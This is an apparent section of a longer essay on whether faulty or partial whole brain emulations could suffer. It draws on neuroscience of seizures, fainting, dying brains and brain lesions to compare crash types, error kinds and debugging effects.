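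Removing the cortex doesn't calm the midbrain's alarm system, however. In the 1920s physiologists found that cats without a cortex hissed, clawed and arched their backs at a light touch. They called this "sham rage" because they assumed such an animal couldn't really be angry. *The Brainstem in Emotion* mentions blood-flow evidence that the cortex restrains the periaqueductal grey less than usual in people with panic disorder. So if a brainstem can feel anything by itself, it may be more easily frightened without a cortex.

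Not every error in this area would be unpleasant. Doctors also stimulate the periaqueductal grey and its surroundings to relieve chronic pain, as they did for the stroke patient whose pain and numbness lifted together. *Network targets for therapeutic brain stimulation* notes that the results vary, perhaps because electrodes, targets and settings differed so much between studies. A small difference in which cells are overactive might determine whether an emulated midbrain was terrified or numb to pain.

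### Three partial emulations

Suppose researchers separately emulate a patch of visual cortex, an insula with the parts of the thalamus that feed it, and a brainstem, each with enough artificial stimulation to keep it active.

According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, in a sudden burst of activity involving frontal and parietal areas. None of the three pieces has those areas, so none should feel anything. But Bayne and colleagues note that the theory requires only something that does the same job as those areas. It also leaves open how many parts of a brain must receive a broadcast, so a supporter might have to accept that a small piece with its own miniature broadcasting system was conscious.

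According to integrated information theory, none of the three would feel much, if anything, on an ordinary computer, but they might be conscious on chips wired like neurons. Supporters of the theory argue that grids of neurons like those in the visual cortex explain why space feels extended, so the patch might have an experience of empty space. It might have this experience even while its neurons are silent, because on this theory neurons contribute by being able to fire. The insula and the brainstem might also be conscious to some degree, but nobody can work out how much. Calculating phi, the theory's measure of consciousness, requires considering every way of dividing the system. A network of n neurons can be cut in two in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways, which for 300 neurons is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

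On midbrain theories like Merker's, the visual patch and the insula would feel nothing. Merker counts the relay parts of the thalamus as belonging to the cortex, so adding them to either piece wouldn't make it conscious. The brainstem could be conscious by itself, and its experience would consist largely of basic urges and emotions.

| Theory | Patch of visual cortex | Insula with thalamus | Brainstem |
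|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Integrated information, ordinary computer | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Integrated information, chips wired like neurons | Perhaps empty space | Something, possibly pain | Possibly a little |
| Midbrain | Nothing | Nothing | Possibly fear or pain |

The visual patch is the least likely of the three to feel distress. Theories under which it could feel anything suggest that the experience would be something like seeing, and stimulating the visual cortex in patients makes them see flashes rather than feel pain.

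The insula is harder to judge. Stimulating the back of it can cause burning pain, but that pain may depend on the rest of the brain. A man known as Roger has lost nearly all of his insula, along with two other regions that some researchers link to self-awareness. According to Scientific American, he could still tell whether he or a program was controlling a box on a screen. In 2016 Justin Feinstein and his colleagues reported that Roger also felt pain, and sometimes reacted to it more strongly than other people. His case shows that the insula isn't necessary for suffering, though the insula and thalamus together might still be enough.

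A brainstem is the most worrying piece. Only one of the three theories clearly predicts that it would feel anything, but the feelings would be terror and pain, and stimulation in patients shows that the midbrain can at least trigger them. Because a brainstem has so few of the brain's neurons, emulating it might take a hundredth of the computing power needed for a whole brain, so a project short of money could easily choose it as a first target. An ethics committee that judged risk by the number of neurons would approve it with little scrutiny.

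Researchers who don't need the periaqueductal grey should leave it out or hold it at a low, fixed level of activity. If they need it, they should start with brief runs and weak inputs, and treat a simulated flight response as a reason to stop and check. The response might only be a reflex, but it would come from the copied circuits, unlike the grooming of Eon's fly.

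## Crashes, abrupt halts and the dying brain

Stopping the run is the obvious response when an emulation seems frightened, but computers also stop on their own. Much of what people fear about dying is how the last moments might feel, so builders need to know whether an emulation has any last moments to experience. That depends on how it stops. The program may halt cleanly between two time steps, the computer may gradually slow down, arithmetic errors may build up until the results are meaningless, or some machines may fail while the others keep computing.

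### Clean halts and slow computers

Each state of an emulation follows from the one before, so halting a run after its millionth state leaves that state and all earlier ones exactly as they would have been if the run had continued. An emulation that was calm until the halt has no further state in which it could notice its thoughts failing. Linssen and Koene note that a simulation's state is typically well defined only before and after each step, so a power cut halfway through a step shouldn't matter either. Half the neurons may have new voltages in memory, but nothing computes what would follow from that mixture.

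Any distress about a clean halt has to come before it. An emulation that learns at noon that its builders will stop it at one o'clock could spend the hour dreading it. *Features of "near-death experience"* (1990) suggests that believing you are dying can be enough to produce much of a near-death experience. It studied 58 patients who remembered unusual experiences from an illness or injury. Thirty of them had never been in danger, though most thought they were, and their experiences were closely similar to those of the 28 who would have died without treatment. Those 28 more often reported enhanced light and sharper thinking.

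An emulation that is in pain when its builders pause it cleanly will be in the same pain when they resume it, with no sense of a break. Halting it for good may be wrong even if it feels nothing as it stops, just as painlessly killing a sleeping person is wrong.

Slowing an emulation down changes even less, because the model goes through the same states in the same order, only more slowly. An emulation running at a tenth of its usual speed could only tell from outside evidence, such as a visitor's voice sounding ten times too fast. By contrast, cooling a human brain slows some chemical reactions more than others, which disrupts the timing between the brain's processes.

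Letting an emulation run slowly is safer than using software that compensates for the slowness. To keep up with a real robot body, a program might lengthen its time steps, which can create false synchrony between neurons, or throw away signals that arrive late. The emulation could feel the effects of either.

### When the numbers blow up

Numerical divergence is different because the model's clock keeps running while its contents go wrong. The simplest way to update a neuron's voltage is to work out how fast it is changing and assume that it keeps changing at that rate for the whole step. If d is the distance from the resting voltage, T is how quickly the voltage settles and Δt is the length of the step, then

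d(next) = d × (1 − Δt / T)

With T at 20 milliseconds and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, d shrinks by half a percent at each step, as it should. But T falls when many channels are open. If it drops to 0.1 milliseconds and the steps are 0.25 milliseconds long, the bracket equals −1.5. The voltage then swings back and forth across its resting value, and each swing is 50% larger than the last. An error of 1 millivolt grows to 58 millivolts in ten steps.

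If nothing interrupts its growth, the neuron's voltage passes the largest number that the usual 64-bit format can hold after about 1,750 steps, or 0.44 simulated seconds. The computer then stores a code meaning "not a number", and any sum that includes this code gives the same code. The neuron never fires again, because the test of whether its voltage has reached the threshold always fails.

So for nearly half a second the neuron fires as fast as the model allows, then goes silent permanently. If this happens to many neurons at once, their last half-second could resemble the start of a seizure. Linssen and Koene mention that some models store numbers in only 8 bits. Depending on the software, a voltage in such a model might stick at the top of its range and keep the neuron firing until someone noticed.

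Builders can prevent almost all of this with little extra computation. If the program checks every voltage after each step and halts when one is impossible for a living cell, a diverging simulation stops cleanly within a few steps.

### Seven seconds without blood

Living brains do not halt cleanly. In a study published in 1943, Ralph Rossen, Herman Kabat and John Anderson stopped the blood flow to people's heads with an inflatable collar that reached full pressure in an eighth of a second. Forster and Whinnery (1992), in *Statistical Analysis of the Human Strangulation Experiments*, re-examined the data for the US Navy, which wanted to know why pilots black out. The subjects included 126 healthy men aged 17 to 31. On average, their eyes stopped moving after about 6 seconds and they lost consciousness at 6.8 seconds. Once the collar deflated, they took about 6 seconds to regain consciousness.

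*Acute Arrest of Cerebral Circulation in Man Revisited* (Smith, 2019) describes the men's reports that their sight blurred and narrowed. Many could still see in the last second but couldn't move their eyes. About half felt numbness, tingling or shooting pains, and one had a pain like an electric shock that made him let go of the switch, deflating the collar. The men were prisoners who had volunteered and could stop the test themselves. The team also tested 11 patients with schizophrenia, and *Experimental Arrest of Cerebral Blood Flow in Human Subjects* (2011) reports that the researchers stopped the flow for up to 100 seconds, which an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve now.

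Fainting is a milder version of the same thing. Lempert, Bauer and Schmidt (1994), in *Syncope*, had 59 healthy students breathe fast while squatting, stand up quickly and then strain against a closed throat. Forty-two fainted completely, for 12 seconds on average. Of these, 60% reported hallucinations, from grey haze and coloured patches to familiar places and people, and four felt that they had left their bodies. Some heard screaming or talking, but no intelligible words. Only 17% called the experience negative, because they felt helpless and disoriented. Many of the others described weightlessness, detachment and peace.

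The fainting students looked much worse than they felt. Thirty-eight of the 42 jerked and 17 moaned. Since only about seven disliked the experience, at least ten or so of those who moaned didn't mind it. Lempert and colleagues attribute the jerks to the lower brainstem. In animals without blood flow to the brain, activity in the cortex stopped after 10 to 12 seconds, while part of the brainstem stayed active for up to 40. So if an emulation's virtual body thrashed during a crash, its builders would learn little from that about what the emulation felt, unless Merker is right that the brainstem can feel by itself.

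Thirteen other students fell over without fully losing consciousness and described being dazed, disoriented and unable to control their movements. A brain that is losing power passes through states like these before its activity stops. An emulation passes through something similar only if simulated time continues while it fails, and its speed then affects how long the failure lasts in simulated time. If a data centre's machines shut down one after another over ten seconds while the rest kept computing, an emulation running at 100 times normal speed would spend almost 17 minutes of simulated time failing.

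### A wave through silent cortex

Minutes after blood flow stops, a second event begins when neurons run out of the energy they need to pump charged atoms across their membranes. According to *Between life and death*, the pumps fail when ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, falls to 13–18% of its normal level. The neurons then lose nearly all their voltage, and the collapse spreads to their neighbours. *The Critical Role of Spreading Depolarizations in Early Brain Injury* gives the speed of this spreading depolarisation as 1 to 9 millimetres a minute.

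In 2018 Jens Dreier and his colleagues reported seeing a wave of depolarization spread through the brains of dying people. They had electrodes in or on the brains of nine patients with devastating injuries whose families and doctors had decided to withdraw life support. In eight of them, electrical activity stopped across all the electrodes at about the same time, and the wave followed 13 to 266 seconds later.

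The wave probably doesn't feel like anything, because the cortex is already silent when the wave crosses it. In awake people, a similar wave probably causes the shimmering lights and blind spots of a migraine aura, but according to *Migraine aura, a predictor of near-death experiences in a crowdsourced study*, they perceive it only if it passes through certain regions of the brain.

Integrate-and-fire neurons can't undergo spreading depolarization because they have no ion pumps. A more detailed emulation could if someone set its pumps too weak, and the wave could then cross the emulated brain while it was awake. The closest software equivalent would be a numerical divergence that spreads through simulated gap junctions. If each junction linked cells a tenth of a millimetre apart and the error moved one cell per 0.25-millisecond step, it would cross a 15-centimetre brain in under 0.4 seconds.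 The biological wave would need at least 17 minutes to cover that distance. The faster failure would leave little time for terror, but its speed is reassuring only if no part of the emulation keeps working afterwards.

### Bursts of fast activity

Some dying brains become more active before they go quiet. In 2013 Jimo Borjigin's group at the University of Michigan stopped the hearts of nine anaesthetised rats. Within 30 seconds, the rats' brains produced a brief surge of gamma waves, rhythms faster than about 25 cycles a second, which were more coordinated than when the rats had been awake. The recordings then went flat.

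In *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations* (2023), Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues, from the same group, looked for a gamma surge in four comatose patients taken off ventilators. Two of them had a surge. Gamma power in the frontal and touch areas rose by between 2 and 391 times, and rhythms in distant regions became more synchronised. The surge included the area at the back of the brain where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, which some neuroscientists think is especially important for consciousness.

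Newspapers treated the rat and human results as a possible explanation of near-death experiences. Xu and colleagues say only that the activity suggests conscious processing, because nobody survived to report anything. The surges might also have been related to seizures. Both patients who had a surge had a history of seizures, and although the scalp recordings showed none in their last hours, they could have missed a small or deep one. Muscle activity and movement account for part of the increase. The 391-fold figure is also less dramatic than it sounds, because some of the areas were nearly silent beforehand.

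Another often-cited case is an 87-year-old man who died while doctors were recording his brain activity after a head injury. According to *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain*, the power of his gamma waves fell after his heart stopped, and only their share of total power rose. According to *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*, his large gamma surge came in the 30 seconds before his heart stopped. The rats' surge came afterwards, so these may not be the same event.

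The weakest step is the inference from gamma waves to experience. Awake people have gamma waves, but in the 1980s Charles Gray and Wolf Singer also recorded strong gamma rhythms in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Even if the surges in dying brains did involve experience, we couldn't tell from them whether it was pleasant. An emulation has no oxygen to run out of, so a surge would need a different cause, such as a failure that silenced inhibitory neurons first. Seizures are a better guide than dying brains to how that might feel.

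### What survivors remember

Some people who survive a cardiac arrest report memories of it. In a Dutch study by Lommel et al. (2001), 62 of 344 survivors (18%) reported a near-death experience. A 2023 study by Sam Parnia and colleagues covered 567 people whose hearts had stopped in hospital. Of these, 53 survived, of whom 28 were well enough to be interviewed. Eleven of the 28 had memories that suggested some awareness. Six described experiences commonly associated with dying, such as reviewing their lives, and others had dreams or remembered waking during the resuscitation.

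Many of these memories are pleasant. One person whose account appears in Parnia et al. (2022) felt no pain and had "never felt so relaxed". But researchers interviewed only 5% of the patients in the 2023 study, so the interviews provide almost no evidence about what the rest experienced.

It's also unclear when the experiences happened, and much of what people remember about nearly dying may come from the brain's recovery. Chest compressions push some blood to the brain, and Parnia's team recorded nearly normal brain rhythms as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, so some memories may come from a brain that was partly working again. A third of the fainting students who hallucinated said that the hallucinations overlapped with their return to consciousness.

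### Losing part of the machine

Most programs that run on many processors would stop if one processor failed, because the others wait for its results before taking the next step. An emulation could keep running if its builders had designed it to tolerate failures, or if its hardware ran in real time without waiting for those results.

The closest thing in medicine to a crash in part of an emulation is the Wada test. Before epilepsy surgery, doctors inject a barbiturate into the artery that feeds most of one hemisphere, to find out what the other can do alone. Within seconds the opposite arm goes limp, and if the drugged hemisphere controls speech, the patient stops talking. Most patients stay awake, and the effect wears off within minutes. Many don't remember afterwards that their arm was limp, especially when the drug went to the right side. Around 1960, Italian doctors reported that drugging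 the left hemisphere often caused weeping and despair, while drugging the right caused cheerfulness. Later researchers often failed to find this pattern.

Patients know that the Wada test is coming and that it will end, but a sudden stroke comes without warning. Most strokes caused by a blocked artery don't hurt at first, and some people with damage to the right hemisphere insist that their paralysed arm is fine. Other patients are terrified because they understand what is happening. The American brain scientist Jill Bolte Taylor, who had a bleed in her left hemisphere in 1996, described both stabbing pain behind one eye and a deep sense of peace. The headache in such cases comes mainly from blood vessels and the membranes around the brain, which an emulation would probably lack.

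A failed chip would be cleaner than a stroke in another way, because there would be no dying tissue at its edge to send waves of depolarisation into the healthy part. How much it mattered would depend on how the builders had divided up the brain:

| What the failed chip was running | Likely result | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| One region | Loss of that region's functions | Stroke |
| Most of one hemisphere | Paralysis on one side, perhaps loss of speech | Wada test |
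| A random sample of neurons from everywhere | Everything works a little worse | Delirium, if the sample is large |
| Mainly inhibitory neurons | Runaway excitation | Seizure |

Assigning each chip a random sample of neurons is popular because it spreads the work evenly, though it sounds like the worst choice for keeping the mind clear if a chip fails. A human emulation would probably need thousands of chips, so losing one would remove a tiny fraction of the neurons. Brain scans find scars from small strokes in roughly one in five older people who never noticed having one, which suggests that a loss of this size would often go unfelt.

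A failed chip could do more harm if the surviving chips kept rereading its last message than if they received nothing from it. If that message contained a millisecond of activity from the pain pathway, they would receive the same millisecond a thousand times per simulated second. The software should treat a missing message as a reason to halt.

### Restarting from an imperfect copy

Linssen and Koene suggest that operators could restore a crashed emulation from an earlier back-up. The restored emulation would remember nothing after the back-up, including the crash. Asking it whether the crash hurt would be as useless as asking a patient about pain during a procedure under midazolam, a sedative that impairs memory.

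Human brains can restart too. In *Complete neurologic recovery after ten minutes of absent cerebral blood flow*, Pennel, Beyersdorf and colleagues describe a patient whose aorta ruptured during surgery. Thanks to rapid cooling, the patient recovered fully after ten minutes without blood flow to the brain. Even spreading depolarisation is reversible at first, and according to *Spreading depolarization* it "can also allow a reboot". It is mainly the structure of the brain that survives such a pause, since the electrical activity has gone.

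Restoring an emulation from a back-up that leaves out fast-changing values may do little harm, because those values would soon have faded anyway. In Shiu's fly model, only 5% of a lost input would have remained after 15 milliseconds. Losing slow-changing values, such as those for neurons' adaptation to morphine, is worse.

Restarting an emulation can also cause trouble. If the builders gave every neuron the same starting voltage, many would reach the threshold together and fire in one burst. In a network like Brunel's, the burst might not die away. Similarly, the men in Rossen's collar mostly convulsed after blood flow returned. They had no convulsions when it returned as soon as their eyes stopped moving, but a delay of several seconds made the convulsions longer and more severe.

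In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and their colleagues at Yale took 32 pig brains from a slaughterhouse, connected them to pumps four hours after death and circulated a blood substitute for six hours. The blood vessels responded to drugs, the cells used oxygen and sugar again, and neurons in slices of the tissue fired when stimulated. But the team saw none of the coordinated, brain-wide activity associated with awareness.

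This is somewhat reassuring about badly damaged restarts, because parts of a brain can evidently work without the whole brain working. But the fluid contained drugs that dampen neurons' activity, and nobody knows what would have happened without them. An emulation's builders would keep adjusting a quiet copy until its activity looked normal. If that took a thousand attempts of 30 seconds each, the emulation could live through more than eight hours of faulty awakenings that the final version would not remember.

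A good back-up makes such guesswork unnecessary. If the builders also save the inputs and any random numbers, they can replay the last few seconds before the crash and check that every neuron fires exactly as it did the first time. A mismatch would reveal a corrupted value before they ran the emulation further. The Yale team had anaesthetic ready in case the pigs' brains showed signs of awareness. Emulation builders could similarly program the run to halt at the first unexpected spike.

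## Do emulation errors more often cause suffering or no experience at all?

Most badly broken emulations will probably feel nothing, for the same reason that most people with catastrophic brain injuries are unconscious rather than in agony. Smaller errors are more dangerous because they can leave a brain able to suffer and are harder to spot, so an emulation with one may run for much longer.

### The errors side by side

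The table pairs each kind of error with the patients who come closest to it. It assumes that software can feel at all.

| Error | Clinical analogue | Patients distressed | Circuits that must still work | Would a developer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little inhibition everywhere | Generalised seizure | Probably few, since awareness goes | Brainstem, thalamus and cortex working together, which the seizure prevents | Yes, from firing rates |
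| Too little inhibition in one patch | Focal seizure | About 3% feel fear and 3% pain | Amygdala or back of the insula, in a brain that is otherwise awake | Only by checking each region |
| Lopsided damage to the pain and temperature pathways | Central pain | About 10% after any stroke, about half after damage to the spinal cord, thalamus or medulla | Thalamus and the cortical areas for pain | Not from firing rates |
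| One setting slightly wrong everywhere | Delirium | Between 30% and 86% | Most of the brain, working badly | Often not, if the emulation is quiet |
| No signals from the eyes | Charles Bonnet syndrome | About 6% of people with poor sight | Higher visual areas, with neurons that adapt | Only if it can report |
| Wrong signals from the body | Phantom limb pain | About 64% | Body map and pain pathway | Only if it can report |
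| No dopamine | Volunteers on dopamine-blocking drugs | 40% to 55% | Striatum | Rarely, since it may look calm |
| Commands never reach the body | Waking up paralysed in surgery | 61% of those who felt paralysed | Most of the brain | Not from behaviour |
| Most long-range connections lost | Vegetative state | Unknown, probably few | The connections that are missing | Yes, since it does nothing |
| One region running alone | Disconnected hemisphere | Nobody can report | Perhaps the upper brainstem | It would look asleep |
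| Machines shutting down one by one | Fainting | 17% | Whatever is still running | Yes |

The percentages can't be meaningfully averaged because they don't measure the same thing. The 64% for phantom pain covers everyone who has lost a limb, while the 61% for paralysis covers only people who woke during surgery, felt paralysed and later told someone. Medical research also concentrates on conditions that bother people. People whose strokes cause burning pain see neurologists, but the many older people whose small strokes go unnoticed don't, and the table omits them. So a random error is probably less likely to hurt than these figures suggest.

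The outcome in the row on missing sight depends on whether the simulated neurons can adapt. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the view that a simulated body only needs to provide a working loop of sensation and movement, as long as the emulation can adjust to it, for instance through simulated plasticity. A model with fixed connections might avoid the hallucinations that adaptation seems to cause, but it also couldn't get used to a crude body.

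### Why the worst damage probably feels like nothing

Consciousness in people seems to need organised activity across large parts of the brain. In 2000 Hume Adams and his colleagues reported on the brains of 49 people who had been in a vegetative state. In some, the cortex, cerebellum and brainstem looked normal, but all 49 had severe damage to the white matter, which contains the long fibres between regions, to the thalamus, or to both. An intact cortex did not keep people conscious when its areas could no longer communicate.

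Tracing errors could do similar damage to an emulation. If the software loses a fibre once every L centimetres on average, the chance that it follows a fibre of length x all the way is

p = e^(−x / L)

If L is 5 centimetres, the software correctly follows 99% of connections half a millimetre long, but only 14% of those 10 centimetres long. The emulation would have healthy local circuits but little communication between distant regions, much like the patients Adams studied.

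Too little brain activity is also associated with unconsciousness. In 2016 Johan Stender and his colleagues published measurements of how much sugar the cortex was using in 131 people with severe brain injuries. A threshold of 42% of the normal rate separated nearly all the patients who showed signs of awareness from those who didn't. Most of that sugar fuels signalling between neurons, so an emulation with far too few spikes would probably fall below any equivalent threshold. Today's fly models, in which less than half a percent of the neurons fire, would fall far below it.

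Metzinger's four conditions for suffering (consciousness, a self-model, states that feel bad, and transparency) give a more general reason to expect many faulty systems not to suffer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that developers could eliminate the risk by reliably preventing any one of the four, and errors might do the same by accident. If each condition independently had an even chance of surviving the errors, only one faulty emulation in 16 would be able to suffer. But the chances are surely not independent, because in a copied brain all four conditions depend on many of the same connections and would tend to work or fail together. If they always failed together, half of faulty emulations would be able to suffer.

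Coma and the vegetative state are limited evidence that emulation errors would cause no experience. Coma rarely lasts more than a few weeks, and patients who survive it either recover awareness or enter a vegetative state, which doctors often misdiagnose. In 2009 Caroline Schnakers and her colleagues found that 18 of 44 patients whom hospital staff considered vegetative showed signs of awareness on a standardised test. Brain scans, as in Bodien's study, find signs of awareness in still more patients. Metzinger simply asserts that people in a coma or under anaesthesia don't suffer. That is probably true of most of them, but some anaesthetised patients squeeze a hand to report pain.

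The other reason is that an emulation's errors may never be large enough to make it unconscious. Cold, liver failure and low sodium all cause confusion before they cause coma. The argument from coma therefore applies only to very large errors, and developers will be working hard to make errors smaller.

### Lesions that remove distress

Some smaller injuries leave people awake but less able to mind pain or threats. In 1928 the Viennese doctors Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a condition now called pain asymbolia, and in 1988 Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues reported six more cases. These patients could tell that a pinprick was painful but reacted to it weakly or not at all, and some smiled. They also hardly responded to threatening gestures. All six had damage to the insula. But Roger still suffers from pain without most of his insula, so losing it doesn't reliably prevent suffering.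 The patients with asymbolia may also have had damage to other connections.

An emulation with pain asymbolia might truthfully say that it was in pain but not be bothered by the pain. Its builders would then overestimate its suffering, a fairly harmless mistake.

Damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes can cause akinetic mutism, in which people are awake but hardly move or speak. In 1983 Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who had recovered from akinetic mutism caused by a stroke. She said she had followed the conversations around her but had nothing to say, and that her mind had been empty. Around the same time Dominique Laplane described people with damage to the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. They could spend hours doing nothing, apparently without boredom, yet do quite complicated tasks when prompted.

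Laplane's patients would look much like Belmaker and Wald on haloperidol, who could also act on demand but were severely anxious the whole time, so a developer couldn't tell the two conditions apart by watching. The conditions may feel different because haloperidol blocks the dopamine signal but leaves the cells that should receive it, which then behave abnormally, whereas a lesion destroys those cells. If so, an emulation with no striatum would be better off than one with a striatum and no dopamine. This is only a guess, since lesions in these areas vary greatly and few such patients have described their inner lives.

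People can also be unaware of their own deficits. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia in 1914 for patients who didn't know, or wouldn't accept, that half their body was paralysed. This spares them distress about the paralysis, but not necessarily about other things. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms has described patients who denied being paralysed but wept over other losses. Many patients become aware of the paralysis within weeks.

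Pain asymbolia and akinetic mutism don't add much to the case that faulty emulations feel nothing. Both are rare because they require damage in particular places, and the people who have them are still conscious.

### More ways to go wrong than right?

The case for suffering starts with the fact that healthy brains restrain their own pain and alarm systems. People can suffer when this restraint fails, as with central pain, and cats without a cortex become easier to enrage. In these cases the missing part was restraining something unpleasant, so its loss produces a feeling instead of removing one.

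A living body keeps its temperature, carbon dioxide, balance and many other things within narrow limits, and people feel bad outside those limits. Suppose an emulation has 20 such settings, and its builders independently have a 90% chance of getting each one into the comfortable range. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.9^20, or about 12%. About 88% of such emulations would therefore have at least one setting in a range that ought to feel bad.

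But a wrong setting hurts only if the brain has a working alarm for it. Pilots who train in low-pressure chambers often feel fine, or even euphoric, while the lack of oxygen impairs their judgement. They feel no air hunger because they can still breathe out carbon dioxide. The number of ways an emulation can suffer therefore depends on how many working alarms it has rather than how many faults, and errors can break the alarms too. An emulation built without a brainstem and hypothalamus would lack many of them.

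Metzinger suggests that a conscious system might also suffer if its self-model were in danger of disintegrating. Some people who take psychedelic drugs are terrified when their sense of self dissolves, but others call it one of the best experiences of their lives, so disintegration alone doesn't determine whether a mind suffers.

He also argues that negative feelings are excessively common even in healthy people, because natural selection shaped human moods to spread genes, not to make people happy. This is plausible, and it implies that even a perfect emulation would sometimes suffer. But it doesn't show that errors would increase suffering, since damage might disrupt the bias towards negative feelings and leave the emulation less miserable.

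### What brain damage does to mood

Strokes are fairly close to a test of whether random brain damage makes people miserable, since they can damage almost any part of the brain. In 2014 Maree Hackett and Kristen Pickles pooled 61 studies of 25,488 stroke survivors and found depression in 31%. Depression is much rarer in the general population, so strokes clearly do harm, though part of the harm is grief over lost abilities. Still, more than two-thirds of the survivors weren't depressed when assessed.

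Damage to certain parts of the brain seems to protect people from post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2008 Michael Koenigs and his colleagues reported on American veterans of the Vietnam War, many of whom had penetrating head wounds. The disorder had developed in 48% of the veterans without brain injuries, 18% of those with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, and none of the 15 men with damage to the amygdala. Among those whose brain injuries spared both areas, the figure was 40%.

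Losing the amygdala does not prevent every kind of fear, however. A rare genetic disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain in a woman known as S.M., who handled snakes and walked through a haunted house without alarm. In 2013 Justin Feinstein's group asked her and two other people with the same kind of damage to breathe air containing 35% carbon dioxide. All three panicked, compared with 3 of 12 people with undamaged brains. An emulation without an amygdala might be calm about almost everything and still feel terror if somebody set its simulated carbon dioxide level too high.

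Local brain damage does not change most people's mood, but it makes a substantial minority miserable and occasionally improves it. That fits badly with the idea that a mind can go wrong in far more unpleasant ways than neutral ones. Errors spread across the whole brain fit the idea better, since delirium frightens many of the people who remember it, and so do wrong signals on channels that carry pain. Early emulations are likely to have all three kinds of fault.

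### Disorders that come with the brain, and disorders that come with the software

*Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* (Krzanowski and Krzanowski, 2023) argues that an emulation of a healthy person would have that person's propensity for mental disorder. Its premises are that all mental functions are functions of the brain, that the human brain has a propensity for mental disorder, and that an emulation by definition reproduces all the functions of the brain. It supports the second premise by noting that 21% of American adults had a mental illness in 2020.

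Krzanowski and Krzanowski's conclusion follows, but it applies to good emulations. They consider only level 5 and above in Sandberg and Bostrom's ranking, where the copy already resembles one particular person, and they exclude partial emulations. They say that flaws introduced during construction would be a second source of disorder, but they don't pursue it. For an early emulation, that second source matters most. Their argument provides a baseline, because an emulation could become depressed even if its builders fixed every bug.

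The 21% figure is an imprecise baseline because it comes from people with bodies, families and jobs, and an emulation's circumstances may be much worse, or conceivably better. The definition of disorder used, from the American Psychiatric Association, also requires a significant disturbance in thinking, emotion or behaviour but not necessarily distress, so it would include mania, which many people enjoy while it lasts.

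Linssen and Koene go further, writing that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could predispose people to mental disorders, or create new kinds "not found in nature" through particular design decisions. For this they cite Krzanowski and Krzanowski, who had set that question aside. Linssen and Koene make the claim in one sentence of a passage about inequality, where they worry that people who can't afford a good emulation would have to live with an impaired one. They don't estimate how likely such disorders are.

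Some emulation errors would probably have causes that never occur in living people, such as a perfectly constant dopamine level or pain signals that a failed chip repeats endlessly. It is less clear whether these causes would produce new kinds of feeling. Many unrelated causes can produce delirium, which suggests that a brain has a limited number of ways to malfunction. An emulation with an unnatural fault might therefore feel something quite familiar. The feeling could last unusually long, though, because a wrong number in a file doesn't wear off as human seizures and drug reactions usually do.

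Linssen and Koene make another point that better supports their prediction. They note that hundreds of genes affect intelligence, each with a tiny effect, and warn that design choices that seem harmless individually could likewise interact strongly when combined. A developer who tested each choice separately might approve all of them and still end up with a disturbed emulation.

### Which faulty emulations run the longest

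Developers stop an inactive emulation and look for the fault, and they do the same, probably faster, if it is convulsing. An emulation that is awake and responsive but not working correctly interests them much more, and they may need to run it for a long time to find the fault.

Suppose a project makes 100 faulty builds:

| Kind of build | Number | Hours each runs | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
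| Inactive | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| Convulsing | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Awake but disturbed | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how far the two ways of counting can diverge. Only 10% of the builds are awake and disturbed, yet they account for 1,000 of the 1,090 hours, or 92%. If a share s of the builds is disturbed, and each of those runs r times as long as the others, their share of the hours is

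sr / (sr + 1 − s)

If s is 10%, the disturbed builds take up half the hours when they run nine times as long as the rest. For example, the disturbed builds might run for about a working day and the others for an hour, which does not seem far-fetched.

Not every disturbed build would suffer. If they suffered as often as delirious patients may, between 30% and 86% of the time, the project would produce 300 to 860 hours of suffering. Those hours would be 28% to 79% of the total and come from only 3 to 9 of the 100 builds. The answer therefore depends on whether we count builds or hours. A randomly chosen faulty build would very probably feel nothing, but a randomly chosen hour of running might well include suffering.

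The weakest assumption is that disturbed builds run for so long. A fictional example in Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) leads to a different split of running time. A company builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then tunes her by trial and error. She is barely coherent for the equivalent of several million years of biological processing. Her thinking then comes to resemble dreaming or psychosis, with a fragmented stream of sensations and emotions, and takes about another million years to become coherent. The dreamlike stage takes up perhaps a quarter of the time at most, because the company keeps Emma running while she is incoherent instead of stopping her.

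Simulating so many years would require either vast numbers of copies or a computer that runs emulations hundreds of thousands of times faster than real time. Bradley and Saad cite a simulation of a human-sized cerebellum that ran 600 times slower than real time. At anything like that speed, leaving an incoherent emulation running would be impractical, so developers would be more likely to stop it, as the 100-build example assumes. Bradley and Saad don't offer Emma as a prediction, and they allow that most emulations might be destroyed too quickly to suffer as she does.

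Moral rules could also change how long emulations run, if Sandberg is right that it may be wrong to switch off a brain-damaged one. He told Live Science he was uncertain whether scientists could even store such an emulation while they tried to make a better one. Under a strict ban on stopping, all 100 builds in the example would run equally long, and the disturbed ones' share of the hours would fall to 10%. That share shows which outcome is typical, but total suffering would be greater because the disturbed builds would run indefinitely.

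Debugging also affects which errors remain. Suppose each round fixes 90% of the remaining errors that cause seizures, but only 20% of those that cause pain without changing the average firing rate. After five rounds, one in 100,000 of the seizure-causing errors would remain, compared with about a third of the painful ones. A project could improve steadily on every measure it tracked while the remaining errors became, on average, more likely to cause pain.

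The tests that Linssen and Koene propose would not close this gap. They suggest comparing firing rates, the intervals between spikes and synchrony, then giving the emulation mazes, memory tasks and language tests. They mention a questionnaire about mystical experiences, but no test of pain or low mood. They also say that it may be best to test an emulation right after the upload, because its personality and wishes could reasonably change once it has lost its body. Testing early is sensible for measuring how faithful the copy is, but it would miss pain that takes weeks to develop and make it easy to dismiss later unhappiness as a normal reaction to being uploaded.

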